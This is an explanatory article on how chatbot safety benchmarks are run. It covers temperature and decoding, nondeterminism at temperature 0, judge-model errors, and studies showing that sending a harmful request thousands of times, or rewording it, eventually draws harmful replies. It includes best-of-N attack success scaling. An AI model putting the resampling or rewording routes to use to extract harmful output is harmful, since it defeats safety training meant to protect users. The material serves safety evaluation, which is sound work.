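# Testing chatbot safety across many conversations instead of single low-temperature answers

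## How does a chatbot choose its words, and how is its safety usually tested?

Chatbot safety testing checks whether a chatbot gives harmful replies, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to a person considering suicide. Developers run these tests before they release a system, and outside organisations publish their own so that buyers and regulators can compare products. Most published tests send the chatbot a single request and grade a single answer. But users hold whole conversations, and because of the way a chatbot produces text, the same request can get a different answer each time someone sends it.

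### From tokens to conversations

A large language model, the program at the core of a chatbot, handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software converts these logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the reply ends.

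Temperature, T, is a setting that enters where logits become probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probability pᵢ is simply proportional to exp(zᵢ). Because exp(zᵢ/T) is the same number as exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, the formula becomes

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In other words, temperature raises each original probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same while the distances between them grow or shrink. Take an invented case in which three tokens could begin the reply to a dangerous request:

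| First token of the reply | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens a refusal | 0.703 | 0.90 | 0.990 | almost exactly 1 |
| opens a partial answer | 0.222 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| opens full compliance | 0.074 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁵ |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the compliant opening from one reply in 100 to about one in 8,000. At 0.01, no tester will ever see it. But if two tokens are nearly tied, with starting probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the second still comes up about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. The formula has no term for harm. Low temperature favours the most likely token, so if that token opens a harmful reply, lowering the temperature makes the harm more frequent.

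The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so by convention "temperature 0" means greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the draws depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The same seed on the same set-up should reproduce the same reply. In practice, even greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, saw some verdicts change between runs at temperature 0, and attributes this to rounding differences in graphics processors and to inconsistency in the model that graded the replies. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and that choice affects every later token.

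One reply drawn in this way is a sample. A prompt's harm probability is the chance that a sampled reply to it is harmful, which depends on both the prompt and the settings. In a conversation, each sampled reply becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A trajectory is one complete course of a conversation, including all the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness from the chatbot's replies but not from the user's messages, so a chatbot at temperature 0 still has as many possible trajectories as there are ways for users to continue the conversation.

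### The usual benchmark

A safety benchmark is typically a fixed list of harmful requests. The tester sends each request once, as a single-turn test (one user message, one reply), gets a verdict on each reply, and averages the verdicts. A multi-turn test has several exchanges, and the chatbot's input at each turn includes the earlier ones.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) put 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, to 56 models and reported the share of replies that fulfilled the request. A reply that gives substantial help counts as fulfilment even if it opens with an apology. Replies with nothing usable count as refusals, including nonsense and replies that open with "Sure". When the team wrote the requests in code or cipher, most models couldn't make sense of them and their fulfilment rates fell by 15 to 68 percentage points, so they scored as safer. Larsen's finer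 labels include a category for partial answers, between refusing and complying.

A person can judge the answers, but at this volume the judge is usually another language model. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels to compare candidate judges, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A small model they had trained for the task scored 0.81 against the human labels and took about 11 seconds for the whole benchmark. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 0.79 and took 260 seconds. A search for stock refusal phrases scored only 0.37.

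Other tests add red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which an attack gets a harmful reply. ASR@N allows N attempts per goal, so an ASR@10 of 30% means that at least one of the ten attempts worked for 30% of the goals.

This design is still in use. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines five evaluations, one of them built on common adversarial techniques. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) defines the refusal rate as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

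However, an average over single verdicts doesn't show how harmful replies are distributed across requests. Suppose that 1% of replies are harmful. One request in a hundred could always get a harmful answer, or every request could get one 1% of the time. With one sample per request, the two cases look the same. In the first case, the developer can find the bad requests and fix the model's answers to them, but in the second, any user who asks often enough will get a harmful answer.

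### Why testers turned the temperature down

Testers use low temperatures mainly to make results repeatable. *A-Bench* (2024), a test of how well models assess AI-generated images, argues that setting the temperature to 0 removes variance because the model gives the same response each time. The accuracy of several small models did not change over five rounds at that setting, but at temperature 1.0 it varied by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points either way. This variation is mostly a nuisance when measuring accuracy, but in a safety test the varied replies can include the unsafe ones the tester is looking for.

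Testers also want to compare models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models in *HELM Safety* because developers had been reporting results on narrow sets of tests that differed between companies. Using the same temperature for every model also makes results easier to compare, but only imperfectly, because the gaps between logits differ across models and the same temperature can therefore leave one model's output more random than another's.

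Collecting more replies per request also takes more work. Xie and colleagues had to generate and grade 24,640 replies with one per request, and ten per request would have raised that to nearly a quarter of a million. If replies to the same request barely vary, nine of every ten would add little.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats taking a few samples per prompt at temperature 0 and averaging across prompts as a fair approximation of standard benchmark practice. Among the exceptions, Xie and colleagues sampled mostly at temperature 0.7 and noted that any fixed setting may miss part of a model's behaviour.

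### What MLCommons did, and what it does now

In April 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI, released a trial version of a safety benchmark with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran it on 13 openly available models, as they report in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They set the temperature to 0.01 and kept a default setting that discards the least likely tokens. A model called LlamaGuard judged the responses.

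Vidgen and colleagues wrote that the low temperature made replies less variable and less creative, which can reduce the risk of unusual and potentially unsafe ones. They acknowledged that models might give a higher proportion of unsafe replies at a higher temperature, and they planned to test several temperatures in future. The setting that made the results reproducible may therefore also have made the models look safer. The researchers also wrote that the benchmark could show that a model was unsafe but not that it was safe, and that nobody should use this version to assess a real system.

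*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the team kept a list of flaws that could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on a successor that would fix them. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) present the result in *AILuminate*. The list includes temperature among the test conditions that can fail to match deployment. MLCommons therefore dropped the uniform, near-zero temperature and required each test to use the temperature that users get by default, or the one that the vendor clearly recommends for the purpose.

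This is an improvement because the score now describes something people use. It also ties the score to one configuration. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as a complete chatbot with all its settings fixed, including temperature, and treats any change that affects the output as creating a different system. A company that builds on the same model but raises the temperature cannot claim the same grade.

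Much of the older design remains. A cloud service sends the prompts one at a time, as MLCommons' *Technical Users* explains, and a group of judge models classifies the replies. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and the score is the percentage of replies that violate the standard. The top grade, "Excellent", requires 0.1% or less, which is at most 12 replies. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system taken from the safest small open models. Ghosh and colleagues name variation between replies to the same prompt as a source of uncertainty, but they calculate error bounds only for the judge models, whose mistakes they believe are the larger problem.

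In mid-2026 MLCommons still described the safety benchmark as single-turn only, and its separate test of resistance to attacks was in draft. By then the AILuminate tests had been run on 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The wide use of these tests makes their design important.

### From steady refusals to safe outputs

Steady refusals at low temperature do not show that everything a chatbot writes will be safe, because these tests check only one reply to each prompt on a list, at the start of a conversation. They do not cover other replies the chatbot could give to the same prompts, prompts that are not on the list, or later turns in a conversation.

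A single test reply is only one of many that a chatbot could give to the same prompt. A prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply will almost certainly pass a single trial, but it will produce about 100 harmful replies if users send it a million times. AILuminate matches the temperature to the product, which makes the sample representative, but it still takes only one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on a shallow benchmark can fail at markedly different rates when testers repeat the same prompts. Some newer benchmarks outside safety run each task more than once. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which tests how well models follow long dialogues, runs every task three times at each provider's default settings. The leading model, GPT-5.5, scored 86.1% when its best run on each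 item counted and 67.1% when all three runs had to succeed.

Resampling answers does not add new prompts to a test. The deployment distribution, the mix of prompts and conversations that a released chatbot meets, may differ considerably from a test set written by contractors. Ghosh and colleagues report that they did not adopt one possible remedy, a published comparison between the test prompts and prompts from a working product. They also report an early study by the company PRISM Eval in which automated rewording raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Making the list of prompts longer may add less than expected. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that about ten well-chosen items could recover the full score on several of them. Testers can therefore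 use fewer items on those benchmarks, but the remaining items add little information about how one model differs from another.

After the first turn, the input to each reply includes what the chatbot itself has already written. Testing only opening requests never covers such inputs, whatever the temperature and however many times each request is repeated. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), a security report from the network-equipment company, argues that widely used benchmarks, including AILuminate, systematically understate the risk from repeated attempts because they are single-turn by design. Some public tests have begun to include longer conversations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a running record of safety results, covers single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 54 models. But those conversations are with an attacker, and a person who talks to a chatbot every evening for a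 month without trying to break anything also produces inputs that no list of first messages contains.

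## Does stable behaviour at low temperature show that a chatbot is safe?

A chatbot is stable on a prompt when repeated samples get the same verdict, and safe on it when those samples are harmless. Some models would be stable but unsafe. Xie and colleagues found that two small open models, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Dolphin-2.2.1-mistral-7b, gave substantial help with more than 90% of unsafe requests, which leaves little room for their behaviour to vary. The stability score Larsen uses is the share of a prompt's samples that received the most common verdict, so a prompt that gets 20 harmful replies out of 20 scores the maximum of 1.0, the same as a prompt that gets 20 refusals.

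Steady refusals are better evidence, but they support a safety claim only if we assume that the chatbot will behave the same way at users' own temperature settings, with their own wording and at any point in their conversations. The assumption about temperature can be badly wrong.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that at T = 1 a chatbot refuses a certain prompt with probability 0.99 and answers it with probability 0.01, and that the first token settles which. At T = 0.2 the exponent 1/T is 5, so the probability of an answer becomes

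0.01⁵ / (0.99⁵ + 0.01⁵) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.951 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about once in ten billion. A tester could send the prompt a million times at T = 0.2 and would almost certainly see a million refusals. A product running at T = 1 would answer one user in a hundred. The test result is correct for T = 0.2, but it gives no warning of what happens at the other setting.

Most replies depend on more than one token, and temperature acts on each token in turn rather than on the whole reply, so greedy decoding may not return even the most likely whole reply. In the following made-up example, the first token starts a refusal with probability 0.6 or a compliant answer with probability 0.4, and a second step completes the reply.

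| First step | Second step | Whole reply at T = 1 | At T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal (0.6) | wording A (0.34) | 0.204 | 0.325 | 1 |
| refusal (0.6) | wording B (0.33) | 0.198 | 0.280 | 0 |
| refusal (0.6) | wording C (0.33) | 0.198 | 0.280 | 0 |
| compliance (0.4) | harmful instructions (0.9) | 0.360 | 0.116 | 0 |
| compliance (0.4) | harmless generalities (0.1) | 0.040 | 0.000002 | 0 |

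Greedy decoding picks the refusal because 0.6 is more than 0.4, then picks wording A, so a hundred runs would all return the same harmless reply. Yet the most likely single reply is the harmful one, at 0.36, because the refusals split their larger total probability among three wordings. At T = 1, more than a third of samples would be harmful. Even at T = 0.2, about one in nine would be, so a low temperature does not always suppress a harmful reply as strongly as it does in the first example.

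### How often verdicts change

Larsen's study, revised in October 2026, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 876 harmful prompts came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and were plain requests with no attack added. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

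Across the 20 replies, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed verdict at least once, depending on the model. Part of that comes from mixing temperatures, so Larsen also counted the changes between the five seeds at each temperature separately:

| Share of prompts whose verdict changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at T = 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
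| at T = 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| at T = 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| at T = 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

With only five samples, a prompt that gets a different verdict one time in 20 will still look stable about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). However, many of the changes are between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts that changed verdict over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so about one prompt in nine got full compliance in some runs but not in others. All four models are small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

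Copyright requests account for much of the instability. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a verdict. On that definition, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen thinks this is because safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the boundary vague for copyrighted text. Where the boundary is vague, a model can be almost equally likely to begin a refusal or a compliant reply, so the verdict varies by chance. The overall rates therefore probably overstate how often verdicts change on the most dangerous requests. But the prompts were categorised by keyword matching, and 15 self-harm prompts are too few to establish that models are consistent on that subject.

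Full compliance was rarest at T = 1, at 3.0% of replies, although verdicts changed most there. Larsen suggests that high-temperature sampling made some replies too incoherent to help anyone, which would make the chatbot less capable without making it safer. It is also possible that a compliant opening was the most likely one on some prompts, so a higher temperature really would make harm rarer there. The published rates do not show how much each explanation contributes.

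Larsen also tested whether one sample per prompt is enough. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict on five replies for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 90.3%. Larsen concludes that one sample is enough at temperature 0 but that testers need more at higher temperatures.

That advice suits a tester who wants to know a model's usual verdict at a given setting, but it is much weaker for testing safety. The 98.7% figure comes from comparing greedy decoding with itself, so it cannot show that a greedy test predicts behaviour at T = 1. A majority verdict also discards harmful replies when they are in the minority, so a prompt that gets three refusals and two harmful replies counts as refused.

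A user who wants the harmful answer can ask again. Larsen found at least one compliant reply for 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, and estimated that in the median case a user would need two attempts to get one. A median of two means the model complied about half the time, so these were mostly common failures. Twenty samples can easily miss a rare failure, and researchers who have drawn thousands of samples per prompt have found failures that smaller tests miss.

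### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict between seeds, even though the seed should make no difference to greedy decoding. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave word-for-word the same reply under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The usual explanation starts with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds many rounded numbers to compute each logit, so the order of addition can change the logit's last digits, which is enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

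The order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order to suit the batch's size and shape. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, as a result, the same prompt at temperature 0 can produce different text depending on whether the server handles it alone or with others.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that rounding alone does not fully explain why results vary. It draws on work by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who showed that the calculation can repeat exactly if the batch keeps the same shape. On a public service, the batch keeps changing because the number of requests does. The software developer Willison finds the researchers' argument convincing and quotes their conclusion that this varying load is the primary reason nearly all such services give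 inconsistent results.

Operators can largely remove the effect by storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). With 16-bit numbers, the study found that using four graphics processors instead of two generally made the probability of the top token vary more, while larger batches made it vary less.

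An outside tester usually controls none of this. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Content generation parameters*, promises only a "best effort" to repeat a reply when the seed is fixed. At higher temperatures, the same numerical shifts slightly alter the probabilities from which the software draws, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out.

Some of the changed verdicts in Larsen's study came from the judge. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical replies to 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed verdicts on one of them. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed verdicts on 9, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed verdicts at temperature 0 were grading errors. The true number may be higher because this check covers only prompts with five identical replies. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed to the errors. Larsen could not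 run the check for the other two models.

A safety test that uses greedy decoding does not guarantee the reply a user will get, even if the product also runs at temperature 0 and the user types exactly the same words, because differences in server load can change the output.

### Why the averages barely move

An earlier result seems to contradict this. Xie and colleagues ran their 440 unsafe requests at temperature 0.7 and repeated the test on six models with greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, Vicuna-7b fulfilled 37% of the requests, up from 32%, and OpenChat-3.5 fulfilled 65%, down from 68%. The rates for the other four models changed by one to three percentage points. The team concluded that greedy decoding had no significant effect on refusals. They also repeated the test at 0.7 three times on 26 open models and found that the overall rates hardly varied.

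Both results can be true, because a benchmark average can stay nearly the same while the verdicts on individual requests change. Suppose a model always refuses 340 of the 440 requests and complies with each of the other 100 half the time. A run will produce about 50 harmful replies, or 11.4%. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from that average, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 replies, or 1.1 percentage points, so the score looks very steady. But between any two runs, about 50 requests will change verdict, about half in each direction, and the changes will nearly cancel.

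Likewise, the difference in the average between two temperatures reflects the number of requests that become harmful minus the number that become harmless, so many verdicts can change even when the difference is small. The five-point rise for Vicuna-7b means that at least about 22 requests changed verdict. Xie and colleagues' result is good evidence that the choice between these two settings would rarely change a model's place in a ranking, but not that a request refused at temperature 0 will also be refused at 0.7.

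Xie and colleagues themselves cite contrary evidence. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that changing decoding settings can noticeably affect a model's safety. For example, raising the temperature could make jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) succeed more often. Partly because of this effect, the TrustLLM benchmark used temperature 1 for its generation tasks to capture possible worst cases.

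An average at one temperature setting does not measure the worst case across several settings. A person who can choose the temperature needs only one setting that produces an unsafe answer to one request, even if the average stays the same. Xie and colleagues accept that testers should ideally cover a range of settings but say they lacked the resources to do so.

### Running the product at low temperature

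If low temperature makes refusals more consistent, a developer could test and release a chatbot at temperature 0. Larsen recommends low temperatures for products where safety is critical. The measurements support this as far as consistency is concerned, since on average 7.8% of prompts changed verdict between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. A user who resends a refused request at low temperature will also usually be refused again, which makes simple repetition less useful as an attack.

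Lowering the temperature works best when the inputs are fixed too. If an information kiosk offers 50 set questions and runs at temperature 0, its developer can read all 50 answers before release. Small numerical differences may still change a few words, but little else can go wrong.

An open chatbot is harder to protect in this way. Low temperature favours the most likely token, so it can make harm more frequent even when refusals are more probable in total. For example, a prompt might have one compliant opening with probability 0.4 and two differently worded refusals with probability 0.3 each. At T = 1 the chatbot would refuse 60% of the time, but with greedy decoding it would comply every time. Four of the six models that Xie and colleagues retested fulfilled slightly more unsafe requests under greedy decoding. The differences are too small to show that greedy decoding is generally more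 dangerous, but they don't suggest that it is safer.

Lowering the temperature does not make users' messages vary less. When Xie and colleagues rewrote requests in technical terms, fulfilment rose by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models they tried this on. Each new wording or conversation history gives the model a different input, which changes the logits and may change which reply is most likely. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the chance variation for each input, but the developer still has to find out which inputs lead to harm.

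Many developers who build on current models can't choose a low temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 says that any value other than the default produces an error on that model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, lists 1.0 as the only permitted value for that model.

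OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they turn the model's reasoning off. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model accepts a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept one when reasoning is off. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can set any temperature.

These restrictions also affect testers. Testers who get an error message at least know that they can't run the low-temperature test they planned. But Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set a temperature and ignore the value, according to a post by the software developer Schmalbach about Google's migration guide. A tester who runs an old script on these models may record the results as "temperature 0" when every reply came from whatever setting Google uses.

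## What appears when the same question is asked thousands of times?

A rare harmful reply becomes likely if someone asks often enough. Suppose that a request has harm probability p and that a tester sends it N times, each time in a new conversation. Each reply is harmless with probability 1 − p, and because the draws are independent, all N replies are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful reply is therefore

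1 − (1 − p)^N

| Harm probability | N = 1 | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 18% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If each reply has a small probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in N samples is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np). At N = 1/p this equals 1/e, or about 0.37, so the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply is about 63% for any small p. For a 95% chance, a tester needs about 3/p samples, or 30,000 when p is 1 in 10,000. Twenty samples per prompt, the number in Larsen's study, would usually miss harmful replies even if p were 1 in 100.

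### Ten thousand replies to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained open models. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sent them without jailbreaks. For each request, each model gave one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1, more than 15 million replies in all. A small judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the team counted replies scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful.

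| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is one request out of 313, and 17.9% is 56. The models' ranking also depends on how many times the tester repeats each request. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it had done so for more.

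The two columns differ in both temperature and number of replies, so either could have caused the increase. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the number of replies matters far more. The researchers sent 100 plain requests from another benchmark to Llama 3.1 8B. A single greedy reply was harmful for 16% of the requests, and a single reply at temperature 1 was harmful for 12%. With more samples at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose to 31% after ten samples, 56% after 100 and 71% after 1,000. At temperature 0.7 it reached 61% after 1,000 samples, so temperature had some effect. Much higher temperatures sharply reduced this share because the replies became incoherent.

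Angell and colleagues tested small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, so their percentages are weak evidence about the strongest chatbots of late 2026. The percentages also cover only openly harmful requests in one wording, and the team found that harmless-looking rewordings could shift a request's harm probability by orders of magnitude.

### How many of the flags are mistakes?

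The more replies a judge grades, the more likely it is to make at least one mistake. Suppose a model never gave a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000. The formula for N samples, with the judge's error rate in place of p, shows that 63% of requests would get at least one flag in 10,000 replies, which is almost exactly Qwen2.5-7B's score. The greedy column would barely change, because the judge would have only about a 3% chance of making any mistake in 313 replies.

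However, the same judge graded all five models. If every flag on Olmo-3-7B was a mistake, and the mistakes fell evenly across requests, the judge's error rate on that model was about one in 50,000. The same rate would produce flags on about 18% of requests for any other model, far below the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This argument fails if the judge makes more mistakes on some models. For example, a long refusal that discusses the topic is probably easier to misread than a one-sentence refusal.

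Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models make mistakes, and they print a few replies with their scores. One reply, scored 0.75, has general information about forged identity documents and includes a warning that making them is illegal. Readers may disagree about how harmful that is. The researchers don't report having people check the flagged replies. Their importance-sampling estimates mostly agree with the counts, but rely on the same judge, so they would repeat its errors.

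Other researchers have asked people to check flagged replies:

- Beyer and colleagues used a StrongREJECT judge with a lower threshold of 0.5. Two people graded 400 of the replies that it had flagged. They confirmed 59% of the flagged greedy replies and 54% of the flags that were the only one in a set of samples.
- Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, compared two other judges on the same replies. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 replies, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

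Biroli's figures imply that even the better judge wrongly flagged about six replies in 10,000. In a test with 10,000 samples per request, that rate would falsely flag nearly every harmless request at least once. The rate may not apply to Angell and colleagues' test, because Biroli's replies came from models under attack and may have been harder to grade.

Several flagged replies to the same request are better evidence than one. If each flag had an independent 54% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 79% with two flags and 98% with five. But the flags are not fully independent, because a judge model that misreads one kind of reply will misread it each time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, also found that a single flag gives low confidence that an attack using repeated sampling really succeeded, and that testers need more flagged samples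 to verify it.

Beyer and colleagues adjusted their results for false flags. For one common attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 samples, the adjustment lowered the success rate only from 65% to 62%, because most successful runs had several flagged replies. But the true reduction may be larger, because their adjusted single-sample rates are consistent with a judge that is right about 79% of the time, not the 59% they measured.

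Repeated sampling probably uncovers real failures, since people in these audits confirmed about half of even the lone flags. The audits do not confirm the exact percentages in Angell and colleagues' table, where lone flags may be less reliable because the judge had many more harmless replies it could wrongly flag. A tester could remove much of the doubt by having a person read the highest-scoring reply to each request, at most 313 replies per model.

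### Why an average harm probability is not enough

Few testers can collect 10,000 replies per request, so most would have to estimate ASR@N from a smaller test. Putting the average harm probability from that test into the formula for N samples gives the wrong ASR@N when the probability differs between requests. The average is 1% in each of the following invented cases.

| How the harm probability is spread | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
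|---|---|---|---|
| every request has 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| half the requests have 2%, half have 0 | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| one request in 100 has 100%, the rest have 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The correct calculation applies the formula to each request separately and averages the results. Applying it to the average harm probability instead gives too high an answer unless all requests have the same probability, because it ignores that further attempts add nothing once a request has produced a harmful reply.

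Measuring each request separately causes a different error, in which the predicted risk is usually too low. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 90% chance that 100 samples will contain none. The tester would then estimate the probability as zero and predict that the request will never produce a harmful reply, although 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

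Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how harm probabilities are spread over the whole set of requests, including those that have not yet failed. Their method, SABER, was developed at Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester. It assumes that the harm probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at p is

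p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A request is still unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the distribution gives the unbroken share, which is 1 − ASR@N:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The integral is easy because multiplying by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N. For large N, the result is approximately

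1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β but not on N. For example, if all harm probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, α and β are both 1 and the exact unbroken share is 1/(N + 1).

The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls as a power of N, and the exponent depends on the requests that are hardest to break. After N attempts, most unbroken requests have a harm probability below about 1/N. For small x, the share of requests with a harm probability below x is proportional to x^α, so the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a harm probability close to zero, so the unbroken share falls slowly. Making ten times as many attempts cuts it in half when α = 0.3 and to a tenth when α = 1.

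To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. The tester then starts from the measured ASR@n and extends the curve:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests have failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the share that still hasn't failed after 1,000 attempts should be 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%. The predicted ASR@1,000 is therefore about 80%.

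Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which put each request's observed success rate into the formula for N samples, had a mean error of 12.04 points. SABER's largest error was for an attack that randomly altered the letters in requests to GPT-4.1-mini. The actual rate was 88.6%, while SABER predicted 82.5% and the baseline predicted 67.0%.

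The average error is smaller than it would be on harder models, because the true ASR@1,000 was above 97% in half of the combinations. The test also extended the curve by only a factor of ten. But the method still worked with 40 visible requests instead of 159, with a mean error of 2.9 points.

The standard Beta model gives every request a nonzero harm probability, so it predicts that every request will eventually get a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests never do, so ASR@N levels off below 100%. A few hundred attempts can't distinguish these requests from ones with a harm probability of one in a million. The fitted values also apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge used in the test.

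### Does the curve keep its shape?

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) used Llama and OLMo models to compare plain harmful requests with requests that included extra text designed to defeat the safety training. For plain requests, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power of the number of samples. The extra text made it fall much faster on weaker models, at an exponential rate, but a stronger OpenAI model still followed a power law under attack.

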